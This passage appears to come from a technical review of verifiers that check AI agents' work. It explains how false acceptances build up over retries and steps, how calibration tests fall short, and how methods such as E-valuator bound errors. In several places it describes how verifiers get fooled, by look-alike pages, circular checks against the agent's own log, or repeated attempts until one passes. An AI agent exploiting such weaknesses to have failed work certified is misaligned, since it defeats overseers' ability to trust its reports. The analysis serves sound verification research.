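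In two of the six tasks the system missed, it verified a failed run by comparing the result with the agent's own work. A replay would repeat this kind of mistake. In one of these tasks, the agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and report the fifth, but its ranking was wrong. The verifier found that the reported document matched the ranking in the agent's log. When the team used a stronger model in all six roles, the verdict changed to "partial", because that model reported only that the log and the file agreed. But the stronger model also accepted a recovered database after comparing it with the agent's own repaired copy.

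This is a different kind of superficial match, because the evidence agrees with the condition only because both come from the same source. In the web shop, this would be like confirming order 4417 by reading the agent's note that it had confirmed order 4417. The stored certificate makes such circular checks visible, which a bare score would not do.

### Slow checks and disturbed evidence

An agent's run on these command-line tasks took about three minutes and cost two cents, but certifying it took tens of minutes, which is too slow to do after every click. The system can also check an agent's claims while the agent works. With this help, the same agent solved 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37, but each task took about ten times as long. The unaided agent didn't get the same extra computing time, so the comparison doesn't show how much of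 the gain came from verification.

Probing can also change what the verifier is trying to inspect. Opening an unread message marks it as read, and leaving a page can discard a half-completed form. VeriCUA instructs its desktop Probe not to save, edit or delete anything, but the same instructions include the computer's administrator password. The design as described does not prevent the Probe from making a change by mistake, whereas CommitJIT uses a read-only browser session.

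A change made by the Probe may not matter if the run is already finished. In the tests, the team recorded each correct outcome before probing began, gave every verifier a fresh replay of the run, and kept only runs that ended the same way in six replays. A per-step verifier lacks these protections because the agent must continue from the state the Probe leaves. If the Probe opens a settings menu and leaves it open, the agent's next click may land on the wrong button.

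Checking a copy avoids this problem but limits what the verifier can find out. The copies in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* have no network connection, so that a check can't depend on a remote service that has changed since the run. In two of the six missed tasks, the decisive checks couldn't run in the copy, in one case because they needed an image-analysis model. A copied desktop could show what the agent typed into a supplier's web shop, but only the live shop could show whether order 4417 went through.

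## How false acceptances build up over retries and steps

Almost every verifier described so far accepts some false conditions. These errors build up because an agent may try the same condition several times, and most tasks need several conditions to be met in a row. We can use basic probability to estimate how quickly the errors build up, but the simplest formulas assume that they are independent, which is rarely true.

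### From one certificate to ten

Certificate precision, the share of accepted conditions that are true, depends on the false acceptance rate *a*, the false rejection rate *r* and *p*, here the chance that an attempt really meets the condition:

precision = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a theoretical paper on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, expresses the same result as odds, which makes the arithmetic easier:

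odds after acceptance = odds before × (1 − *r*)/*a*

With *a* = *r* = 0.1, an acceptance multiplies the odds that the attempt succeeded by 9. If half of all attempts succeed, the odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1, a precision of 90%. If one attempt in five succeeds, the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a precision of 69%.

If a task needs *n* certificates and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are true is precision^*n*. For a ten-step task:

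| Attempts that succeed | Precision of one certificate | All ten certificates true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 35% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.5% |

Andrade and colleagues found that GPT-5 accepted 86% of successful web and desktop runs and rejected 78% of failed ones. If a per-step verifier had the same rates and half the attempts succeeded, its precision would be 80%, and the formula would give a 10% chance that all ten certificates are true. The rates for steps could differ, because judging a step may be easier or harder than judging a whole run.

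False rejections compound too, as in the argument for CommitJIT's selective checks, but they have little effect on precision. In the first row of the table, eliminating them would raise the chance that all ten certificates are true from 35% to only 39%, while halving the false acceptance rate would raise it to 58%. A 90% chance would require a precision of about 99% per certificate. With *r* still at 10%, *a* would then have to be below 1% if half the attempts succeed, and below about 0.25% if one in five does.

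Precision alone is much less informative about the whole chain when errors are not independent. Aksu gives limits that hold however the errors are related. Ten certificates, each with 90% precision, could all be true in anywhere from 0% of runs, if every run contains exactly one mistake, to 90%, if all the mistakes fall in the same tenth of runs.

### Trying again until the verifier accepts

Suppose the agent keeps trying until the verifier accepts or it has used *b* attempts. The chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt is

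*s* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

and the chance that it accepts something within *b* attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*b*. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that the chance of ending with a correct accepted answer is this number multiplied by the precision. More attempts therefore lead to more certificates, but the same share of them is false. With *p* = 0.2 and *a* = *r* = 0.1:

| Attempts allowed | True certificate | False certificate | No certificate |
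|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| 3 | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| 30 | 69% | 31% | almost 0% |

Retries help here because the agent ends up with many more true certificates, but they also mean it almost never detects that it is stuck.

The precision stays constant only if every attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, some conditions can't be met at all, such as finding a fact in a collection of passages that doesn't contain it. For an unreachable condition, *p* is zero and any acceptance is false. The chance of a false certificate within *b* attempts is

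1 − (1 − *a*)^*b*

If each attempt has a false acceptance probability of *a* = 0.1, independent of the others, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 27% over three attempts and 96% over thirty. Jeong and colleagues allow three attempts per condition in TravelPlanner and thirty in ScienceWorld before the agent replans.

These percentages illustrate the two budgets and aren't estimates of either system's performance. TravelPlanner's checks are programs, so they don't have a one-in-ten chance of accepting an unaffordable hotel. In ScienceWorld, the simulator often rejects a command, and the software then returns zero without calling the model. If that happened in half of the thirty attempts, the chance of a false certificate would be 79%. The budget of three also applies to HotpotQA, MuSiQue and AssistantBench, where a language model does much of the judging.

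The more attempts an agent is allowed, the stricter its verifier needs to be. Thirty attempts at *a* = 1% carry a 26% risk of at least one false acceptance, about the same as three attempts at 10%.

When only some conditions are reachable, certificates issued on later attempts are less reliable. Suppose half the conditions can't be met and the other half succeed on 50% of attempts, again with *a* = *r* = 0.1. Certificates issued on the first attempt have a precision of 75%. This falls to 55% on the third attempt and 2% on the tenth. By then the agent has certified nearly all the reachable conditions, so almost everything it is still trying is impossible. Across all certificates, precision is 75% with a limit of one attempt per condition, 69% with three and 46% with thirty.

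*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models a similar mix of easy and hard tasks with an imperfect verifier. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes how generating more solutions to a hard problem makes it more likely that at least one passes the verifier and enters the training set, whether or not it is correct.

The number of attempts is therefore evidence of how reliable a certificate is. SDP already logs failed attempts, so it could mark a condition accepted on the tenth try as less reliable than one accepted on the first.

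### Repeated verdicts on the same evidence

The retry formula assumes the verdicts are independent, but an average *a* of 10% can arise in different ways. The verifier might have a 10% chance of accepting any false condition on each check, or it might always accept one false condition in ten and never accept the others. After thirty attempts at an unreachable condition, the chance of a false certificate is 96% in the first case and still 10% in the second.

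Real verifiers fall somewhere in between. Jeong and colleagues turn off the model's randomness for nearly all calls, so the same condition and observation should produce the same verdict. Another attempt then adds a new risk of false acceptance only if it changes what the verifier reads. If a verifier has correctly rejected a page that reads "Order 4471 confirmed", it is unlikely to accept that page after a reload, but thirty different pages would each carry their own risk of error.

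The same correlation makes a second opinion less useful. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models judging 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. A third of these answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had accepted wrong answers independently at the average rate of about 51%, the share would have been about 15%.

Iyengar then compared a single verdict with a majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge. Voting raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Precision falls when false acceptances grow by a larger factor than correct ones. Here false acceptances grew by 5% and correct ones by 3%, so voting made the pooled precision slightly worse. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, voting cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised correct ones by 7%, so precision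 improved. The answers came from Llama 3.1 70B, an old model, and the rates are for finished answers rather than steps. Still, the effect of voting varied, so a team can't assume it will help without testing it on its own cases.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) argues in a theoretical setting that repeating independent checks on one answer can make a verdict more reliable, but that repeated agreement by a trained judge doesn't show that the judge is sound.

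### One verdict for several conditions

SDP's count *k* creates extreme correlation, because one verdict can certify several conditions. Suppose a plan has ten conditions and certificates have 90% precision. With ten independent verdicts, one per condition, all ten conditions are true in 35% of runs. If five independent verdicts each certify a pair of conditions that are true or false together, the figure rises to 59%.

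Runs average one false certificate each, with or without paired conditions. With paired conditions, fewer runs contain an error, but the runs with errors average 2.4 false certificates instead of 1.5. One misread page could thus lead the verifier to certify both "order 4417 is confirmed" and "the supplier has been notified", leaving the agent with two records that seem to support each other.

This calculation probably makes the count look better than it is, because it assumes that a verdict on two conditions is as reliable as a verdict on one. The agent chose its action to satisfy the first condition, so the second must come true as a side effect, which may be less likely. By the odds formula, a lower chance of success means lower precision.

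Jeong and colleagues have a good reason to allow more than one certificate per action, however. They estimate that a limit of one would reduce the ScienceWorld score from 59.2 to 32.0, because runs would need more steps than the budget allows. A compromise would be to judge each condition in a separate call on the same observation. This would require more model calls but no extra actions, and it would let the verifier accept the first condition without being led to accept the second. Both calls could still misread the observation.

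### What happens after a false state

The chain formula also assumes that one false certificate doesn't affect the next. In the experiments below, several teams inserted errors into an agent's information and measured the effects. None of them inserted a false certificate into an agent with a per-step verifier, but each experiment tests part of the process.

The simplest experiment is by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave a model a list of words, each with a number, and asked it to keep a running total as new words arrived. They replaced its earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then checked whether it added the next number correctly to whatever total it had. This way, an old mistake didn't automatically make the new answer wrong.

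The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, and it affected larger models too. It probably happens because models learn to continue the text they are given, including its mistakes. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected, so the effect may be small for current agents. But reasoning can't reveal that a certified state is false if that state is the agent's only information about the fact.

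Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, tested false information about the world instead. Their agent, based on Qwen3-14B, did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulator. About a quarter of the way through each run, the software replaced one observation with an earlier one, without changing the simulated house. The agent therefore read something that had been true but might not be any longer. These are success rates for whole runs on the same 75 tasks:

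| What the agent received at that moment | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The correct observation | 81% |
| A message that the observation was unavailable | 72% |
| The observation from one step earlier | 68% |
| The observation from two steps earlier | 60% |

The agent did worse with an old observation than with none. The gap between the last row and the missing observation is only nine tasks, so the result needs replication, but it makes sense because an agent that knows it lacks information can look again, while one with a plausible false observation has no reason to. This supports marking a doubtful condition as unresolved instead of certifying it. A false certificate could also do more damage than these figures indicate, because it stays in the record, while Xiao's agent received correct observations again from the next step.

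Rechecking every certificate could break runs that were going well. On a separate set of 106 tasks, forcing the agent to look again after an outdated observation turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. After a correct observation, it turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures. In another test, a forced second look rescued 10 runs, but 8 of those also succeeded when the software hid the new observation from the agent. In most of these cases, the interruption itself seems to have mattered more than the corrected information.

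The harm also depends on how many later steps read the false information. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted factual errors into the input of groups of agents answering HotpotQA questions together. Across six ways of organising the agents and three Qwen models, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when the error was in the agents' shared input, but by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared.

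A wrongly certified state is closer to the shared error, because every later step may rely on it. In a group, an agent with the right information can outvote or correct another. When a single agent certifies the wrong film director, there is no other agent that has read the other passage and can correct the mistake.

Later errors can do more damage than earlier ones. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) inserted wrong numbers into Qwen2.5-7B's written solutions to school mathematics problems. An error in the last of four steps caused a 52% drop in accuracy, compared with 15% for one in the second step. An early error leaves the model more opportunities to notice and repair it. A model can rewrite a reasoning step, but an agent that acts on an early mistake may have sent an email or bought something before it notices.

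### When later steps expose the error

Agents notice many of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined errors that occurred naturally in 1,259 runs. The agents later corrected 54.8% of 1,202 errors on OSWorld's desktop tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors on web tasks. Half of these corrections came within two steps on the desktop and three on the web. In one run, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed one step later, and reopened the airline's site.

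On the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its errors, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6%. Better models may therefore correct more of the errors that the chain formula predicts.

Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs in which they corrected every error, but in 18.0% of runs in which they corrected only some and 20.6% of runs in which they corrected none. These figures don't prove that correcting errors causes success, because easy tasks probably make both more likely. A run with partial correction must also contain at least two errors, which suggests a harder task.

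The errors Duan describes are an agent's own mistakes, not wrong verdicts by a verifier. An agent with certified states may find it harder to recover from a wrong verdict, because the earlier step is recorded as a success. In SDP, the agent never reopens a certificate, so a contradiction can help only by making a later condition fail.

A long retry budget can hide that signal. Suppose the verifier has wrongly certified "order 4417 is confirmed", and the shop books couriers only for confirmed orders. The next condition, "a courier is booked for order 4417", is now unreachable. If the verifier rejects every attempt, the agent calls REPLAN, which can read the record of failures and might propose confirming the order again. By the retry formula with *a* = 0.1, the verifier rejects every attempt 73% of the time with a budget of three, but only 4% of the time with a budget of thirty. Otherwise,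 it falsely certifies the courier booking too.

An explicit refusal from the shop is easy to recognise, so *a* should be well below 10% in this case. A false acceptance is more likely when the failed booking leads to a page that looks like a confirmation.

To measure properly how false acceptances build up, researchers would need to follow individual false certificates through later steps. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes a suitable design for chains of agents, in which researchers insert factual errors into early outputs and track whether later agents correct, preserve, weaken or amplify each one.

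### The ablation that removes VALIDATE

An *ablation* removes one part of a system to find out how much it contributes. Jeong and colleagues estimated the scores that SDP would get if VALIDATE accepted every condition:

| Task set | Normal score | Estimated score without VALIDATE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 31.8 | 19.0 | 0.60 |
| ScienceWorld | 59.2 | 15.7 | 0.27 |
| HotpotQA | 67.2 | 16.2 | 0.24 |
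| MuSiQue | 51.9 | 10.1 | 0.19 |

Jeong and colleagues calculated all four estimates the same way as the HotpotQA figure discussed earlier, by multiplying the normal score by the share of certified steps that passed on the first attempt. They call this share *action fidelity*, *f*. Because the drops come from this calculation, they are not strong evidence that the verifier prevents false certificates.

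The team treats a first attempt as correct if VALIDATE accepted it. This tests the verifier against its own verdicts, so a false acceptance on the first attempt counts as a correct action.

This adds little new information. For AssistantBench, the ratio in the table is the share of certified steps that passed the first time, about 60%, which follows from the earlier figure of about 40% with at least one rejection.

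If all attempts are alike and every condition is eventually certified, *f* is simply *s*, the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt. Very different verifiers can have the same *s*:

| Verifier | Attempts that succeed | *a* | *r* | Attempts accepted (*s*) | Certificate precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 26% | 0% | 0% | 26% | 100% |
| Wrong one time in ten | 20% | 10% | 10% | 26% | 69% |
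| Accepts at random | 20% | 26% | 74% | 26% | 20% |

All three would have an *f* of about 0.26, close to the ratio for ScienceWorld. In the ablation, a verifier that ignores the observation would therefore appear to preserve almost three-quarters of the score. The method can't measure the false acceptance rate, or even show that it is below the rate for random guessing.

Jeong and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation, which is that their method assumes an unchecked error wouldn't change the agent's later actions. They expect the real drop to be larger because errors would spread. That is plausible, but the drop could also be smaller if the agent noticed and corrected some errors, as Duan's agents did.

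Even a real run without VALIDATE would be hard to interpret, because accepting everything also removes the retries. An SDP agent with seven conditions would stop after about seven actions, while the benchmark's solution for boiling water takes 36 actions, so the agent would score low even if the verifier's judgement had little value. ReAct, a simpler agent that chooses each action from its history and has no per-step verifier, scored 36.4 on ScienceWorld with the same model, more than twice the estimate for SDP without VALIDATE.

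A fairer test would replace VALIDATE with a program that accepts attempts at random, at the same overall rate. The agent would still retry about as often, so the difference in scores would reflect the verifier's judgement. Measuring *a* would also require labelling each condition as true or false at the moment of the verdict. In ScienceWorld, a program could do this for many conditions, because the simulator tracks facts such as whether the pot contains water and how hot it is.

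## What calibration tests can guarantee about a verifier

Once someone has labelled a set of conditions as true or false, they can test a verifier on it. The results might support any of three claims:

1. The verifier's scores match frequencies on average. Of the conditions it scores at 0.95, for example, about 95% are true. This property is *calibration*.
2. The false acceptance rate *a* is below some limit, such as 1%.
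3. This particular certificate is true, so order 4417 really is confirmed.

It is easy to mistake evidence of calibration for evidence of a limit on *a*. Neither establishes that a particular certificate is true.

### Calibrated scores and accepted look-alikes

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 conditions in the web shop. It scores each at either 0.95 or 0.05, and accepts those with the higher score:

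| | Score 0.95 (accepted) | Score 0.05 (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition true | 760 | 10 |
| Condition false, look-alike page | 40 | 0 |
| Condition false, error page | 0 | 190 |

These scores are perfectly calibrated, since 760 of the 800 conditions scored at 0.95 are true, as are 10 of the 200 scored at 0.05. But the verifier accepts 40 of the 230 false conditions, so *a* is 17%, and it accepts every look-alike.

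Calibration does provide some information about certificate precision, which is also 95% here, but only while the mix of cases stays the same. If the number of look-alikes triples to 120, precision falls to 86% while the scores stay at 0.95.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for the opposite error. A calibrated verifier scores 99% of runs at 0.005 and 1% of runs at 0.5. A user who wants to reject at most 1% of successful runs might reject every score below 0.01. But successes are so rare that about half of them score 0.005, and the user would reject all of those.

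A verifier can be calibrated and still be useless. In the table, 77% of the conditions are true, so a verifier that scored every page at 0.77 would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing any page from another. Sadhuka and colleagues tested verifiers that predict the outcome of a whole run from its steps so far. One had an average gap of only 0.053 between its scores and the observed success rates, but its AUROC was 0.602, not far above chance. Another had a larger gap of 0.184 but a better AUROC of 0.692.

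Some papers use "calibrated" in a different sense, to describe scores that rank runs well. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model score pairs of runs on the same task. Using the probabilities of the 20 most likely scores, instead of only the most likely one, raised the share of pairs in which the successful run scored higher from 73.1% to 77.5%. The paper describes the new scores as better calibrated, but these percentages measure how well the verifier ranks whole runs. Good ranking doesn't limit false acceptance, because one run would still rank first if both had failed.

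Calibration is hard to test when errors are rare. *The Verification Tax* (2026) calculates how precisely a test set can measure the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Of five benchmarks, only MMLU, with 14,042 exam questions, was large enough to measure this gap to well within 5 percentage points. AgentProcessBench is smaller, with 8,509 labelled steps.

A good score also doesn't show whether order 4417 is confirmed. The 0.95 describes a group of 800 pages, and the agent has only one of them. If that page reads "Order 4471 confirmed", the certificate is false. To find out whether order 4417 is confirmed, the agent needs more evidence about it, such as the supplier's record.

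### Why a limit of 1% takes about 300 cases

To put a limit on *a*, a developer collects observations for which the condition is false and counts how many the verifier accepts. If the cases are independent, the chance of no acceptances in *n* cases is (1 − *a*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *a* at which this chance drops to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

A single acceptance raises the number of cases needed by more than half:

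| Limit on *a* | Cases needed with no acceptances | Cases needed with one acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.25% | about 1,200 | about 1,900 |

A ten-step task may need one of the two stricter limits to have a 90% chance that all its certificates are true.

The cases also have to be independent. Suppose a developer takes ten screenshots of each of thirty pages. A verifier that misreads one screenshot of a page will probably misread the other nine, so the 300 screenshots may be worth little more than thirty cases, which would give a limit of about 10%.

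Each label must describe a single condition, and errors in human labels can distort the result in either direction. Jeong and colleagues report 79% for HotpotQA and 60% for MuSiQue, but these figures concern final answers, so they don't limit *a* for a single hop.

### Random negatives and near misses

The easiest way to collect false conditions is to pair each condition with a page from a different task. A developer might pair "order 4417 is confirmed" with 300 weather forecasts, find that the verifier rejects them all, and report that *a* is below 1%. That bound is correct for weather forecasts, but the test doesn't cover the pages an agent sees after clicking the wrong row in a shop.

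Since *a* depends on how common look-alikes are among the failures, the test cases need to include at least a realistic share of them.

A newer model isn't necessarily better at judging near misses. In *SIN-Bench*, Gemini 3 Pro got 25.0% of them right, compared with 41.7% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSynth*, show a good way to build a harder test. They started with desktop runs that people had confirmed as successful and made two kinds of altered copies. In the near misses, a small change meant the goal was no longer met. For example, a file name was slightly wrong, or a file was saved in a similar-looking folder. In the harmless variants, the goal was still met, but a window had a different size or the browser had extra tabs. The verifier accepted 12% of the near misses and 94% of the harmless variants. Both rates are for short tasks of up to ten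 actions, which fall between a single step and a long run.

The harmless variants are important to the test because a verifier that rejected anything unusual would do well on the near misses but wrongly reject these variants.

If the verifier accepts near misses more often than any other kind of failure, an upper limit on *a* for near misses also holds for any mix of failures. But researchers can only construct the near misses they think of, so a test set should also include look-alikes from real runs.

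Some methods try to avoid labelling. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) tests a method that runs a verifier several times on each item and sorts the items into two groups by how often the verifier accepts them. The method estimated that one verifier accepted 23% of invalid items, when the true figure was 49%. This probably happens because an invalid item that the verifier nearly always accepts looks the same to this method as a valid one. The direction of the error varied between model families, so a developer can't apply a standard correction.

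### Retries, new models and redesigned websites

A limit on *a* applies to a single verdict, and the chance of falsely certifying a condition can be higher because the agent may try again. By the retry formula, if *a* is 1% and the agent makes thirty attempts at an unreachable condition, the chance of a false certificate could be as high as 26%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an *a* of about 0.03%, and showing that *a* is that low would take about 9,000 false cases with no acceptances.

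Testing the whole procedure would take less work. The developer could choose 300 independent conditions that can't be met, let the agent use its full budget on each, and count the certificates. If there are none, the upper limit on the false-certification rate is 1% per unreachable condition, regardless of how errors on successive attempts are related.

The limit also applies only to the system the developer tested, so an upgraded agent needs a new test. Andrade and colleagues found that verifiers accept more failures from stronger web agents, and Iyengar found the same pattern when two sizes of Llama 3.1 answered mathematics problems. For 16 of 19 scoring models, the larger Llama's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often.

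An error rate averaged over many tasks can also mislead. Iyengar found that a model judging software patches was more lenient on easy issues. Using a separate error rate for each issue cut the forecast error from 5.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Both results are for finished answers or patches, not individual steps.

A redesigned website can raise *a* without any change to the agent or the verifier. If the shop starts to list recent orders beside each confirmation message, the new pages will contain look-alikes that weren't in the test. The old test cases can still show whether a new verifier does worse on the old pages, but they can't put a limit on *a* for the new ones.

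### E-valuator: stopping runs that will probably fail

A verifier that scores every step gives a run many chances to trigger a mistake. E-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues first released in December 2025, handles this problem for one kind of mistake, stopping a run that would have succeeded. It works with any verifier that produces scores:

1. The developer collects a few hundred finished runs, with the verifier's score at each step and a label for whether the final answer was right, and splits them into two halves.
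2. On one half, the software fits a simple statistical model for each step number. The model uses the scores so far to estimate *g*, the chance that the run will succeed.
3. The software converts *g* into a ratio, *M*, of how likely these scores are in a failed run to how likely they are in a successful one. If π is the share of runs that succeed, *M* = [(1 − *g*)/*g*] × [π/(1 − π)].
4. For each successful run in the other half, the software records the highest value that *M* reached. It then sets a threshold that at most a chosen share of successful runs, α, should ever cross.
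5. In a new run, the software recalculates *M* after every step and stops the run if *M* crosses the threshold.

For example, if 60% of runs succeed and a run's current scores put its estimated chance of success at 20%, *M* is 4 × 1.5 = 6, meaning that such scores are six times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one.

The fourth step makes it safe to check *M* as often as the user likes, because the threshold is based on the highest value in each run and so accounts for every chance a successful run has to cross it. The method also accounts for random variation in the calibration sample. To be 95% confident that it will stop no more than 1% of successful runs, it needs at least 299 successful runs in the second half, the same number as in the test for false acceptances.

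Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks. The verifier was either Claude Haiku 3.5 or a small model trained to score reasoning steps. E-valuator stayed within the chosen limit on all six sets. Recalibrating the verifier's scores and using α as the cutoff did not reliably do so. These are the results for whole runs on HotpotQA, with a limit of 40%:

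| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier scores, with α as the cutoff | 60% | 84% |
| *M* with a threshold from theory | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw scores with E-valuator's way of setting the threshold | 12% | 36% |

The threshold from theory would respect the limit if *M* were exact, but the software has to estimate *M* from data.

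Stopping runs early reduces computation but loses some correct answers. On one set of mathematics problems, E-valuator used 84% of the usual tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

The guarantee covers only how often successful runs are flagged. A rule that never flagged anything would satisfy it but let every failed run pass. In the HotpotQA test, E-valuator let 22% of failed runs pass. If half of all runs would have succeeded, only about 76% of the unflagged runs would be successes, so the absence of a flag does not certify a run.

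Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a developer can swap the two hypotheses to limit missed failures instead. The developer would set the threshold using failed runs, and the software would approve a run only when the evidence of success was stronger than in nearly all failed runs. Their experiments don't test this version. It would need enough failed runs that look successful, and its labels would still describe whole runs rather than individual steps.

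### A limit on acceptance across retries

Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, consider a system that revises a candidate until its score is good enough, much as an agent retries a condition until the verifier accepts. They show that a fixed score cutoff is unsafe because each further attempt gives a wrong candidate another chance to pass.

The method compares each candidate's score with the scores of a pool of wrong candidates that scored unusually high. It computes *p*, the share of the pool that scored at least as high as the current candidate. It then converts *p* into a measure of evidence, combines the evidence from all attempts, and releases a candidate only when the total reaches 1/α.

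One standard way to do this is to multiply the values of 1/(2√*p*). A score that only 1% of the pool matches contributes a factor of 5, and one that a quarter of the pool matches leaves the product unchanged. Two scores in the top 1% give a product of 25, which is above the 20 needed for a limit of 5%.

This limits the chance that the system ever releases anything on a task it can't solve. The guarantee assumes that future failures on such tasks won't tend to score higher than the failures in the pool, so the developer has to rebuild the pool when the agent, the verifier or the kind of task changes.

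The limit does not cover wrong candidates on tasks that the system could eventually solve. Suppose the agent clicks the wrong row on its first attempt but would have confirmed order 4417 on its second. If the verifier accepts the first attempt, that error does not count toward the limit. Cho and Sun tested the method on programming problems, but not on websites or desktops. It prematurely released fewer wrong programs than simpler stopping rules did.

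### Multiplying the evidence from several checks

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) limit false acceptance without using scores. Their verifier is a person who questions a language model about a claim, but the same arithmetic works for other verifiers.

The evidence starts at 1. Each check has a known upper limit, *q*, on the chance that a false claim passes it. A pass multiplies the evidence by 1/*q*, and a failure ends the review with a rejection. The verifier accepts once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the false acceptance rate the user will tolerate.

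With *q* = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the evidence has to reach 100. It rises to 5 after one passed check, 25 after two and 125 after three, so the verifier needs three checks. The probability that a false claim passes all three is at most 0.2³, or 0.8%.

The rule works because the evidence for a false claim can't grow on average. Each check multiplies it by 1/*q* with probability at most *q*, and otherwise sets it to zero. Its average therefore never exceeds 1, so it can reach 100 in at most one case in a hundred.

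The price is more false rejections. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and the errors are independent, three checks reject 14%.

#### The limit must hold given the earlier checks

The third check's *q* must be correct for false claims that have already passed the first two. If the verifier reads the same page three times, its errors will probably repeat, so the later checks have a *q* close to 1 and add almost no evidence.

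*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the false acceptance rate after repeated checks. Let *U* be the chance that the verifier accepts a particular false candidate in one check. The candidate passes all *t* independent checks with probability *U*^*t*, so the false acceptance rate is the average of *U*^*t* over all false candidates. If *U* is 0.2 for every candidate, three checks reduce the rate from 20% to 0.8%. If *U* is 0.8 for a quarter of candidates and zero for the rest, one check also accepts 20%, but three checks accept 12.8%. If *U* is 1 for a fifth of candidates and zero for the rest, the rate stays at 20% however many checks the verifier runs.

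Using a separate factor for each check is more likely to be justified when the checks use different evidence. For example, an agent could read the confirmation page, open the order's own record, and ask the supplier's system for a list of open orders. But a developer would still have to measure *q* for the second check on false conditions that passed the first, and these are rare if the first check works well. It may be simpler to test all three checks together on 300 false conditions.

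Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by taking *q* from the structure of the task. In their example, an organiser checks a conference schedule against one requirement per round, picked at random from a complete list of *J* requirements. If the schedule has a conflict, each round has at least a 1/*J* chance of finding it, whatever happened in earlier rounds, so *q* is 1 − 1/*J*.

This limit is reliable but weak. If there are 100 requirements, false acceptance is limited to 5%, and a person carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, the organiser would need more than 300 passed checks. The checker's mistakes also weaken stronger checks. In the example with *q* = 0.2, the same 90% reliability raises the effective *q* to 0.28, so the verifier needs four passes instead of three.

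The limit applies to one review of one fixed claim. If the model revises its answer, a new review begins, and Zhang and colleagues state that their theorems don't control the error over repeated cycles of revision and review. An agent with thirty attempts could allow for this by dividing δ by thirty. The evidence for each attempt would then have to reach 3,000, which takes five passed checks at *q* = 0.2.

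### When the verifier lacks the knowledge to judge

More checks help only if the verifier can recognise an error. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested this with pairs of models on multiple-choice questions. One model chooses an answer and supports it with three to five claims. The other model, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim, for up to twelve rounds. An answer counts as accepted here only if the verifier approves it and the first model has never changed it.

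The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a version of GPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is harder and covers more subjects. Zhang and colleagues give the counts, which are for finished answers rather than steps:

| Questions | Answering model | Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) | 94% |
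| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) | 15% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) | 59% |

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku's acceptance of an answer raised the odds that it was right by a factor of about 4.5. On HLE, the factor was about 0.8, so an accepted answer was slightly less likely to be right than before the check. That small drop could be chance, but Haiku's acceptance was no evidence that an HLE answer was right.

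A test on GPQA Diamond would not have predicted this, because the 95% interval for Haiku's false acceptance rate there only reaches about 28%, below the 32% on HLE. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. This is plausible, but they didn't analyse the challenges to confirm it.

The stronger pair of models did not have a lower false acceptance rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 37% of GPT-5.5's wrong answers. Its approval was informative only because it accepted right answers twice as often.

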